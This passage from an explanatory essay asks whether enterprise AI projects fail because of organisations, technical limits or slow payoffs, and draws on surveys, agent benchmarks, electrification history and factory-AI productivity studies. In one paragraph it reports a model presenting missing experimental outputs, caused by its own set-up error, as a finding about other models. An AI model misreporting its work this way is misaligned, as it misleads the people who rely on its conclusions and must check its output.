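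Weave could have changed only some of these features. Its executives could have settled on one goal. They could also have required staff to answer the developers' emails within a set time or appointed a go-between, as Karunakaran recommended to Stanford HAI. But the differences between stores are part of the task, so only some of the failure had an organisational cause.

Weave's search for a ready-made tool could have provided a better test, but the researchers finished their fieldwork while Weave was still exploring its options. If a bought tool had worked with the same managers and the same conflicting goals, the first tool would have been at least partly to blame. A second failure would have strengthened the organisational explanation.

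The successful project may have made later ones harder by giving employees who remember it a reason to be less helpful. Weave's allocators willingly helped the developers. One joked that the company would not need allocators if it had perfect forecasts, adding, "But you don't!" By December 2023 Weave employed about half as many allocators, apparently because the better forecasts needed less human correction.

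### Evidence from projects that succeeded

Some who blame organisations point to the difficulties that successful firms faced. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examined 51 successful deployments at 41 organisations. According to MCPBundles' *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments*, the hardest challenges in 77% of cases were change management, data quality and process redesign. MCPBundles concludes that "the technology was never the hard part".

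One would expect this result even if most failures were technical, because the sample includes only deployments whose systems worked well enough. It leaves out every project that failed because the technology did not work. Data quality, too, is only sometimes an organisational problem.

A more useful finding is that 61% of the successful organisations had an earlier AI project that failed, which allows a comparison between two projects at the same organisation. State of AI says the failure revealed an organisational gap, which the organisation fixed in its second attempt. But AI models improved quickly in these years, so many of the second attempts probably also used a better model.

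Surveys that compare well-run firms with others have a similar weakness. The advisory firm Gartner (2025) found that 63% of leaders in organisations with "high AI maturity" analysed financial risks, calculated returns and measured the effect on customers. Gartner says this helps them sustain their success. An equally possible explanation is that firms with successful projects have more returns to measure. TechInformed raises the same objection to another Gartner survey, which linked management practices to high returns without showing that one caused the other.

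### When the wrong problem is a problem AI cannot solve

When an AI project fails because managers chose the wrong problem, a limit of the technology may also be to blame. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders of infrastructure and operations, the departments that keep a company's computers and networks running. Of these leaders, 57% reported at least one failed AI initiative, according to National Technology News' *Only 28% of AI infrastructure projects meet ROI expectations, Gartner says*. Of the AI uses they described, 28% fully succeeded and 20% failed outright.

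Gartner blamed the failures largely on projects that were too ambitious or poorly scoped, and said many leaders had expected too much, too fast. Yet the leaders saw failures most often in automatic fault repair, "self-healing" infrastructure and agents that manage workflows within and between systems. In these jobs, an AI system has to find the right action and carry it out without damaging anything else. Automating them is too ambitious only if AI cannot do them reliably.

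A project is too ambitious when its goal exceeds what the system can do. The firm could prevent the failure by lowering the goal, and the supplier could prevent it by improving the system, so the failure has both an organisational and a technical cause.

Suppose the car insurer also uses its invoice system to settle disputed claims, and the system gets a third of them wrong. A consultant tells the insurer that it should have kept to routine invoices. That would have prevented the failure, but the insurer would still lack the automated way to settle disputes that it wanted. If every task the AI does badly counts as a bad choice of task, no evidence could count against the view that organisations are to blame.

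It is fairer to hold the firm's aim fixed and ask whether the firm could have achieved it with the system it had. RAND's pricing model passes this test, because the leaders wanted profit and could have had the same algorithm optimise for it. Self-repairing networks may well fail the test.

Supporters of the organisational position can reply that knowing what AI can do is part of a manager's job, and RAND did advise leaders to have technical experts judge whether a project is feasible. They can also point out that many tasks can be divided. An agent might diagnose network faults and leave the repairs to an engineer, which would save some labour at much less risk. Firms that followed this advice would waste less money. But giving this advice means accepting that the systems could not do all the work that firms wanted, so it supports only the weaker version of the premise about what AI can do.

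### Who assigns the blame

Most people who explain why AI projects fail have an interest in the answer. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of RAND's interviewees were engineers without management roles, so the results may lean towards blaming leaders. Engineers may not know the commercial reasons for a manager's decision to cancel a project. It is also more comfortable for them to remember a manager's indecision than the shortcomings of the model.

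However, RAND's interviewees blamed technical staff as well as their bosses. The study calls failures that start with technical staff "bottom-up-driven failures", and they include cases where engineers chase the newest tools. The interviewees also named the immaturity of the technology as a cause, although people who build AI for a living might be reluctant to do so.

Those who sell help with AI have a more obvious interest in blaming organisations. *Dodge the collision of lofty AI vision and failed integration* (2025), by the software company SAS, repeated NANDA's explanation that a "learning gap" and poor integration were to blame. Fraunhofer USA, an applied research organisation, cited RAND's study in a leaflet about integrating AI that ended by inviting readers to become its partners.

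In *Prioritize Human Factors*, written for the human resources association SHRM, Bradford (2024) found human factors behind RAND's five causes of failure, including those RAND had described in technical terms. She called this her "between-the-lines" reading. She also thought HR professionals were "uniquely positioned" to lead the training that firms needed.

Software companies that blame their customers' organisations protect their products, consultancies that do so find work, and business schools fill their courses. The people with most to gain from blaming the technology are managers whose projects failed, and they rarely publish reports about it. Published opinion would therefore lean towards organisational causes even if technical causes were equally common. Having an interest does not make a diagnosis wrong, and HR specialists may notice problems with training because they know about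 training. But many writers who blame organisations also rely on the same few studies, so their agreement adds little to the original evidence.

Agreement between people with opposing interests is more informative. Arijit Sengupta, the founder of the AI company Aible, told Fortune (2022) that projects fail because data scientists learn to judge a model by how well it predicts rather than by what it does for the business. He had a commercial interest in saying so, because Aible promised customers that they would not have to pay unless they saw a positive business impact within 30 days. RAND's engineers blamed leaders for failing to explain what the business needed, while Sengupta blamed the engineers' training, but both described models optimised for the wrong measure of success.

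## The case that the technology is to blame

Supporters of the technical position think AI systems often can't do the work firms give them, while supporters of the organisational position assume they can. A system may read one invoice perfectly and still be unable to run an invoice department, where each payment depends on a long chain of steps, the same garages send bills every month and some claims are unlike any the system has processed before. If a system can't handle these conditions, the project will fail even at a firm with clear goals and willing staff. The engineers RAND interviewed listed problems too difficult for AI among the root causes of project failure.

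### How small errors add up

Suppose the car insurer's system takes twenty steps to settle an invoice, such as finding the policy, reading each line of the bill and working out what the customer owes. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, the system gets the whole invoice right with probability *p*²⁰. It would get 36% of invoices right if each step succeeded 95% of the time, and 82% if each step succeeded 99% of the time. To get 95% of invoices right, it would have to succeed at about 99.7% of the steps.

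Even when 82% of invoices are correct, a clerk has to check every invoice, because nobody knows which 18 or so in each 100 contain a mistake.

If the insurer skips the checking, whether automation saves money depends on what mistakes cost. If automating an invoice saves $5 and a wrong payment costs $200 on average to put right, the insurer breaks even when 2.5% of invoices are wrong. It loses about $31 an invoice at 99% accuracy per step, and gains about $1 at 99.9%. Hardly anyone would notice that improvement in a demonstration, but it makes a failed project profitable without any change in the firm.

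But real errors are not independent. Suppose 5% of the invoices are handwritten, and the system gets every step wrong on those and every step right on the rest. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, but 95% of invoices come out right, rather than 36%. At the other extreme, the same number of errors could be spread one per invoice, making every invoice wrong. Errors usually cluster, partly because hard cases are hard at several steps and partly because one mistake causes others. If the system picks the wrong policy, it will probably also get the cover, the customer's share and the payment wrong, but all those errors affect only one invoice. The 36% figure is therefore probably too low.

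Clustering helps the insurer most when staff can tell in advance which cases are hard. They can easily spot handwritten invoices and send them to a clerk, but a typed invoice for a car whose policy has an unusual exclusion looks like all the others.

Checking and retrying can also raise the success rate. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors at each step, never rejects correct work, and gives the system one more try. If each try has a 95% chance of success, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 98.8%, and the system gets 79% of invoices right instead of 36%. But this assumes that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, and a system that read a smudged 3 as an 8 may well do so again. Some steps also can't be undone and retried, such as a payment sent to the wrong garage.

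### Memory and rare cases

An invoice reader that does not retain clerks' corrections is an example of the technical half of what NANDA called the "learning gap". In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI introduced a test of whether AI systems improve at a complex board game as they gain experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that they struggled to do so. A board game is very different from work in an insurance office, and developers have released several stronger models since, but the result suggests that NANDA's respondents were not simply using their tools badly.

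Rare cases limit the savings even when the system handles every common case correctly. If one invoice in ten is unusual, and those invoices take up half of the clerks' time, a system that handles the other nine still leaves half of the work. The insurer may have planned to dismiss most of its clerks based on a 90% success rate.

### Tests on paid freelance work

These arguments show how a well-run project could fail for technical reasons, but tests are needed to show whether current systems are too weak. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields from architecture and animation to data analysis. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Each agent received the brief and the files, and three people compared its work with the freelancer's. The work passed only if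 at least two of them agreed that it was as good as the freelancer's or better and that a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent at publication, Manus, submitted work that passed evaluation on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at sound editing, logos, report writing and code for interactive charts.

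Those scores are now out of date. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the test with the company Scale AI, evaluated newer models. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The leaderboard at Scale Labs has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project. The best score has risen more than eightfold in about a year, but the best agent still fails on nearly four projects in five.

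Some of the increase came from better software around the models. For the mid-2026 round, the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This is still technical progress, but a firm that only buys chatbot subscriptions may not benefit from it.

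Agents also cost money when they fail. The Center allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, not counting the cost of paying someone to pick out the acceptable ones. Most attempts probably cost less, but an agent that succeeds one time in six could still cost a firm more than a freelancer.

The Center's attempt to automate the judging shows how hard it is to pick out the good results. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human evaluators'. On newer models, the judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas people had passed 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model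 was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it to notice the problem, and operating such software is one of the things agents do worst. If an AI checker has the same weaknesses as the AI worker, it will catch far fewer than the 80% of errors in the insurer's example. The judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could still help a firm choose between them.

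The Center found that agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer. If each hour of work carried the same risk of a mistake, the rate would have fallen. Agents could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. Most failures on this test therefore seem to come from missing abilities rather than accumulated small errors. However, human hours are only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent takes, and the Center accepts that longer coding tasks do tend to be harder for AI. Invoice processing is probably more like coding than transcribing music, because it follows a fixed sequence of steps.

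The mix of projects also limits what the test can show about business. One project is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring, but few firms start automating with jewellery design. An agent that fails at this task may still be good at customer service or data entry.

### Tests on office work

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is closer to an ordinary office. It simulates a software company with its own websites and data, where agents browse, write code, run programs and talk to colleagues. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on this test, language models play the colleagues, and a program checks each task at several points, giving partial credit for unfinished work. The best early agent completed 30% of the tasks by itself. The early agents could do many of the simpler tasks, but not the long and difficult ones.

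A newer test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour working days in which an agent's responsibilities change and it must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. The two tests set different tasks, so the 69.6% cannot be compared directly with the earlier test's 30%. But the models all worked in the same simulated organisations, so the spread in their scores is good evidence for the technical position. A project that used one of the 13 weaker models for such work would probably fail, and its managers might well blame themselves rather than the model.

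In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which gave a much more favourable picture than the Remote Labor Index did at about the same time. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, and industry experts graded the results. The best models were already approaching the experts in the quality of their work, and scores were rising at a roughly steady rate.

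The two results are compatible because the tests cover different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval tests work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, whereas the projects in their own test run from the brief to the finished product. A model can write a good section of a report and still be unable to deliver a complete building plan. In February 2026 Epoch AI concluded that economic tests like these do track usefulness, but that their tasks are too self-contained for good results to indicate full automation.

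Some recent tests are deliberately much harder. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report a best score of 12% on work such as chip design, quantitative trading and materials science. They chose to leave out insurance, so a car insurer can learn little from that score about how well AI would handle its invoices.

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

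The researchers scored the results on the points they would check in an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of these points on average in the October 2026 round. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these newer models met the standard for an employee, nor did the other four Hong tested.

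A model that scores 65% does not necessarily save 65% of the work, because some points are much easier than others and someone still has to find and fix the errors. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and checking the set-up would have required a colleague to repeat much of the work.

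Hong and colleagues suggest that this explains why AI's economic effect has lagged behind its test scores. A person has to review everything a model does until it meets the full standard, at which point the firm can hand over the whole task at once. This had already happened at Epoch with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one at the first attempt, so the researchers dropped that task from the test and now partly automate it in their daily work. Dropping tasks that models have mastered also keeps the average score down, so the 65% somewhat understates the models' progress.

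### Old failures and new models

Most of the failure figures describe projects that used much weaker systems than those of late 2026. S&P Global ran its later survey at the end of 2024, and NANDA finished its research by the middle of 2025, months before the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Some of those projects may have failed for technical reasons that no longer apply.

Evidence from ordinary text work suggests the same. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are studying how workers rate AI's performance on more than 3,000 labour-market tasks. According to AI CERTS's *MIT AI Study Signals Predictable Workplace Automation*, evaluators would have used about 50% of outputs without edits in mid-2024 and nearly 65% a year later. At the 2024 rate, a firm that automated a typical writing task would have had to correct about half the results.

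Agents have also become better at operating ordinary software, which matters because most business processes run through it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Simple errors and invented facts would have ruined an invoice project in 2024. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, still found areas where the newest Claude model fell well behind people, but he wrote that the gaps were no longer about these problems.

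A firm that abandoned a pilot in 2024 will not notice any of this unless it tries again. The insurer could run its old batch of invoices through a current model in an afternoon. If the new model gets the difficult invoices right, the original failure was at least partly technical. The published tests don't show how many abandoned projects would now succeed, because some never had a clear purpose.

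Those who blame the technology also have to explain why abandonment rose sharply between S&P Global's two surveys, when models were improving. One explanation is that firms attempt more difficult tasks as models improve, so the failure rate can rise even though the same task succeeds more often. This is plausible, but it could be used to explain any failure rate. Measuring success on a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem. On the Remote Labor Index, the projects stayed the same while the systems changed, and success rose sharply.

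### Clear briefs and vague managers

Supporters of the organisational position can reply that these tests leave out much of what goes wrong in firms. The freelancers who had done the projects supplied the briefs and files, and Mazeika and colleagues checked that these were sufficient. They also excluded work that required talking to the client or belonging to a team. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because it consists of complete, self-contained tasks, each with a clear brief. An agent that scored 100% on such a test could still fail in a real firm, where it may get a one-line request, three conflicting spreadsheets and nobody to ask.

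The reply is a sound warning about high scores, but it makes low scores stronger evidence against organisational explanations. When an agent has a clear goal and all the files and still delivers an eight-second video, poor management did not cause the failure. As scores rise, the tests rule out fewer organisational explanations, because a system that succeeds with a good brief may still fail in a firm that doesn't provide one.

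GDPval gives some direct support to the reply. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they had more context for a task, so a firm could improve its results by writing better instructions for the model it already has. If that were enough to rescue a project, the failure would have had an organisational cause. They also found that models did better with more reasoning effort and better supporting software, which are improvements to the system.

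People who blame the technology reasonably reply that coping with unclear instructions is itself a capability. Firms often give human employees vague instructions, and a competent new clerk looks for the missing file, notices that two spreadsheets disagree and asks which one is right. The models Epoch tested had about as much information as a new employee, and they did worst on the open-ended tasks that called for judgment. If a person would have succeeded with the same poor brief, it seems odd to blame only the brief.

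Failures that stem from a vague brief have both organisational and technical causes. As agents get better at asking questions, vague briefs should cause fewer failures, but only at firms that have agreed on a goal, which Weave had not done.

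## The case that most apparent failures are slow payoffs

A project can also look like a failure because somebody judged it too early. Suppose the car insurer has clear goals and a system that reads invoices well, but its costs have risen after a year because the clerks spent months correcting old policy records and learning new procedures. People who think most apparent failures are slow payoffs would expect this. They compare AI to electric motors and computers, which they say paid off fully only after firms had also invested in training, data and new ways of working.

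### Electric motors in old factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the computer to the dynamo, an electric generator. American factories had begun to use electric power by the end of the nineteenth century, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains the delay.

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first, many owners used electric motors only to turn sections of the old shafting. This arrangement, called group drive, left the factory's layout unchanged. Under unit drive, which spread in the 1920s, each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one department for repairs while the others kept running.

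Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) grew by more than 5% a year in manufacturing, after about thirty years of growth below 1%. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the surge in American factory productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to save labour. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and higher labour costs. British factories also electrified, but their productivity growth rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between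 1924 and 1937.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Fully electrified mills were also more productive than those that still used some steam or water power. This fits the layout explanation, although some of the fully electrified mills may have been newer or better run.

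Damron's estimates average over all the years after a mill electrified, so they could miss a brief early loss, but they show no sign of a long one. Most of the delay came before adoption. Owners had steam engines that still worked, and many lacked the capital to replace them or were too far from a power station. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant were more likely to electrify than those farther away.

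Electrification is therefore a better precedent for firms that have not yet adopted AI than for firms that adopted it and saw no return. A mill owner who still used steam in 1905 had yet to adopt electricity, so he had no failed project. The closest match to a disappointing AI project is group drive, where the owner bought electric motors but kept the old layout and gained less than he could have.

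### Computers and the productivity statistics

The economist Robert Solow made the best-known remark about slow payoffs in a 1987 book review, *We'd better watch out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

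David's answer was that computers had only reached the stage that electricity reached around 1900. A simpler explanation is that computers were not really everywhere, because they made up a small share of the economy and its capital. Triplett (1999) lists this first among the common explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. The figures David and Wright cite are consistent with it. Computing equipment supplied less than 2% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, and about 14% in 1990.

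Such a small share could hardly have moved the national average much, even if every computer project had paid off at once. Solow's paradox therefore doesn't show that computer projects typically began with a loss.

### How a hidden investment lowers measured productivity

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that part of the early disappointment with a new technology is a measurement error. Complementary investments create lasting value, but accountants and statisticians rarely count it as an asset.

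Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing $100,000 of goods a year. Five of them stop production work for a year to redesign the firm's processes. They then go back to production, and the new processes raise everyone's output by 4%.

| | Before | Year of redesign | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in production | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Measured output | $10.0m | $9.5m | $10.4m |
| Uncounted asset built | $0 | $0.5m | $0 |
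| Output including the asset | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.4m |

In the year of the redesign, measured output per worker falls by 5%, although the staff are working as hard as before and five of them are building an asset. If the asset is worth the $500,000 it cost, the firm's true output has not changed. The next year, measured output rises by 9.5%. That year's accounts don't show the cost of the redesign, which the firm needs 15 months of the extra $400,000 a year to recover.

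Economists usually calculate productivity growth as whatever growth in output remains after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour:

*g*(productivity) = *g*(output) − *s*(capital) × *g*(capital) − *s*(labour) × *g*(labour)

Here *g* is a growth rate and *s* is an input's share of the value of output. The firm's measured capital and number of employees stay the same throughout, so the formula gives productivity growth of −5% and then +9.5%. The first figure is too low because the formula omits the asset from output, and the second is too high because it omits the asset from inputs.

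A firm can also suffer a real loss while it adjusts. Suppose the new processes confuse the other 95 workers, who make only $9 million of goods in the year of the redesign. Half of the $1 million shortfall paid for the asset, but the other half was lost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include such adjustment costs in their model and assume that they grow disproportionately when a firm invests faster.

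Now suppose the five workers spend the year on a redesign that never works. Measured output falls by the same 5%, so the first year's accounts look the same whether the firm has made a good investment or wasted its money.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate hidden investment across the economy. If investors value a firm at much more than its visible assets, they attribute part of the difference to uncounted assets. This works only if investors are roughly right, because a stock market bubble would also look like hidden assets. In a revised version of their paper, they estimate that true US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap therefore added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over that period. Most of the gap came from software and, to a lesser extent, computer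 hardware, while the effect of AI was still small.

### American factories that adopted AI early

The most direct test of the J-curve for AI comes from American manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey, run with the US Census Bureau, that asked plants about AI in tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and about technologies such as machine vision. About 28,500 plants answered for 2021. The paper also uses separate records on about 55,000 manufacturing firms for 2012 and 2017.

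McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and few used much. When asked what had prevented or delayed its use, 43% of plant managers named cost, 28% the lack of a suitable use, 12% a lack of expertise and 9% employees' attitudes. More productive plants were no more likely to adopt AI later, and the researchers conclude that organisational readiness is a key barrier. The managers' answers only partly support this conclusion, because a plant may lack a suitable use for AI if the available systems can't do its work.

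The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use and estimated how productivity changed when the index was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how widely the plants differ from their average.

| Comparison | Period | Productivity with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|---|
| Between similar plants | 2021 | 1.33% lower |
| Within the same firm over time | 2012–2017 | About 2% lower |
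| Between plants with and without a reported AI skills gap | 2021 | 44% lower |
| Later growth of firms using AI in 2017 | 2017–2021 | 0.3% higher |

Plants that use AI tend to be larger and better equipped, so at first sight they produce more. Output per worker hardly differed between heavy and light users of AI once the comparison allowed for plants' size, age, industry, management practices, staff education, other digital technology and equipment. The 1.33% loss appeared only when the comparison also allowed for how much capital each plant had.

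Comparing each firm with itself over time removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as a good location. The comparison assumes that hardly any firm used AI in 2012, which is reasonable given how few did in 2017.

The 44% figure comes from comparing plants whose managers had named a lack of AI skills as a barrier with plants whose managers had not. The researchers chose AI skills because they wanted a reason for using AI that had nothing to do with how well a plant was run. If AI skills affect productivity only by leading a plant to use more AI, any difference in productivity between the two groups must be due to AI.

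Plants that did not report a skills gap scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use and had about 6% lower output per worker. To estimate the effect of a full standard deviation of AI use, the researchers in effect divided the second difference by the first, which multiplies it by twelve. On their logarithmic scale, −0.064 divided by 0.083 is about −0.77, a 54% fall in output per worker. The fall is 44% when they also allow for capital.

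Multiplying by twelve also magnifies any flaw in the comparison. If plants without a reported skills gap were 1% less productive for some other reason, that alone would produce an apparent loss of about 11%. This could happen if ambitious managers were more likely to have looked into AI closely enough to notice which skills they lacked.

McElheran and colleagues tested their assumption on two groups in which reported expertise made no difference to AI use: workshops that make small, varied orders, and firms with a single site. As they expected, they found no significant productivity gap in either group, but the margins of error are wide enough to include a gap of 6%.

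The 44% figure describes the plants, about 3% of the sample, that adopted AI only because they did not see a skills gap, and the paper doesn't present it as typical. These plants were much less likely than average to have digitised most of their information, so their AI systems probably had poorer data. The losses of 1% to 2% are a better guide to the average user, although errors in measuring AI use may make them too small.

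MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports a larger loss of around 60 percentage points, taken from an April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues. The difference seems to be mostly in the units, because the later estimate is −0.587 on a logarithmic scale, which is close to 60 "points" but means a fall of 44%.

### Signs of disruption and later growth

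Using the skills comparison again, McElheran and colleagues found that AI led plants to accumulate more unfinished stock, use more robots and employ fewer people. The increase in unfinished stock is the most informative of these results because many American plants practise lean production, which keeps such stock to a minimum so that workers notice faults quickly. If it builds up, the new system has probably disrupted the flow of work.

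These signs suggest that at least part of the early loss was real and not just uncounted investment. However, unfinished goods would also accumulate in a plant where the AI did not work, so the signs do not show that a payoff was coming.

The evidence for a payoff comes from the years after 2017. At firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher in 2017, employment grew by 0.8% more over the next four years, revenue by 0.5% more and output per worker by 0.3% more. Employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5% over the same period.

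This is the upturn that the J-curve predicts, but it is small. The earlier loss was about 2%, and by 2021 the average early user had recovered less than a fifth of it. This comparison is approximate because the two figures measure productivity in slightly different ways. The researchers could not tell when each firm had started using AI, or when its gains would exceed its losses.

### Why older plants lost more

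Losses depended heavily on the firm's age. For 2012 to 2017, the estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use changed a firm's productivity by about 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age), where ln is the natural logarithm. That is a loss of about 2% for a firm aged 25 and 4% for one aged 50, while firms younger than about 13 gained from the start. If these estimates are right, many young firms never had an initial loss to recover from.

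McElheran and colleagues think older plants lose more because they have more accumulated experience for a new system to disrupt. They point to an American car plant where workers wrote the problems they noticed on whiteboards so engineers and managers could fix the causes. Such routines let the whole plant use line workers' tacit knowledge.

In plants at least 25 years old, AI use led to a sharp decline in structured management practices, such as setting targets and regularly reviewing performance. Two practices declined in particular: having ordinary workers review performance figures, and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The plants may have replaced the people who did this work, or assumed the new system made it unnecessary.

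The researchers attribute roughly half of the old plants' productivity loss to this decline, but a third is a fairer reading of their numbers. They estimate that AI cut productivity at these plants by 68%, and that dropping the practices alone would have cut it by 32%. If a plant starts at 100, losing the practices takes it down to 68, and everything else takes it from 68 to 32, which is a much larger proportional fall. The April 2025 draft gave the share as one third. Both estimates also depend on the skills comparison, so the share is less certain than either fraction suggests.

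This part of the loss has an organisational cause, because a plant could install the same AI system without dropping its performance reviews. Waiting isn't always the right response to a dip, since a plant that has stopped listening to its workers may need to start listening to them again.

A firm with several plants may also see the cost of AI but miss some of the benefit if it checks only the plant with the AI system. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants that did not use AI were about 40% more productive when other plants in the same firm did. That figure relies on the same kind of comparison as the 44% loss and is probably too large, but checking only the plant with AI would miss any effect of this kind.

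### When the gains have to appear

A manager can say that almost any disappointing project needs more time. Historical examples make this easy, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a generation's delay for electricity and half a century of stagnant wages in the British industrial revolution. If AI projects may take that long, nobody could refute the delayed-payoff position within a manager's career. David and Wright, more carefully, thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to come.

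National productivity statistics also can't show whether AI projects have failed or are just slow to pay off. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) notes that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. That slowdown began well before most firms were investing in AI, so AI projects cannot have caused it.

A firm can make the claim testable by stating in advance what it is building and what should improve first. The insurer might predict that its clerks will have to correct 30% of invoices in the first month, 15% in the sixth and 5% in the twelfth, and that the project will cover its costs within 30 months. If the clerks are still correcting 30% in the sixth month, the manager can no longer say that the project is merely in its expensive phase.

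The position also depends on firms making the investments that are supposed to pay off. Most firms in Deloitte's survey, and in the research that Blake cites, had not significantly redesigned jobs or workflows around AI. Some may have invested in training or data instead. But a firm that bought an AI system and changed nothing has no hidden asset that could pay off later. Unless hidden investment is much more common than these surveys suggest, slow payoffs are unlikely to explain *most* apparent failures.

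The slow-payoff explanation best fits projects with no measured return, especially under NANDA's rule that success had to show within six months. It fits abandoned projects less well, because they will never pay off. Its supporters have to argue that the firms gave up too soon, which requires knowing what would have happened if the firms had carried on.

### Only survivors reach the upturn

McElheran and colleagues could measure growth to 2021 only for firms that were still in their records that year. Suppose ten firms adopt AI, two go bankrupt and the other eight each grow by 5%. If each bankruptcy counts as a loss of 100%, the average for all ten is a loss of 16%, but data on the survivors alone would show a gain of 5%. Firms that don't use AI go bankrupt too, so comparing the surviving firms in each group is misleading only if AI users failed more often. The researchers acknowledge that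 their growth estimates are less reliable than their estimates of the early loss, and probably too favourable.

A manager deciding whether to continue also needs to know whether continuing is worthwhile. The growth figures compare firms by how much AI they used in 2017, whether or not they still used it in 2021. Some may have given up on AI and grown for other reasons. To support the advice to keep spending, researchers would have to compare firms that continued through the dip with similar firms that stopped.

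### Factory AI and today's models

The AI in these surveys predates ChatGPT and was mostly software that predicted demand, detected faults in images or controlled machines. Installing it often meant fitting sensors, collecting data and training a model for one production line. An office worker can start using a general-purpose tool in minutes, so the early loss should be much smaller. An agent that processes invoices is more like the factory systems, because the firm has to connect it to other software and change how people work.

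Today's models can also do some of the complementary investment. If an AI system writes the code that connects the insurer's policy records to its payment software, the dip will be shallower and shorter than it was for a plant that relied on its own engineers in 2017. Redesigning jobs and agreeing on goals will probably not speed up as much.

Rapid progress in AI also makes some of these investments lose their value sooner. A factory owner who installed electric motors in 1920 could expect to use them for years, but firms now replace AI models within months. The insurer might spend a year writing rules to make up for its model's mistakes, then switch to a model that doesn't make them. The corrected policy records would still be useful.

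## Whether productivity gains are missing or only unmeasured

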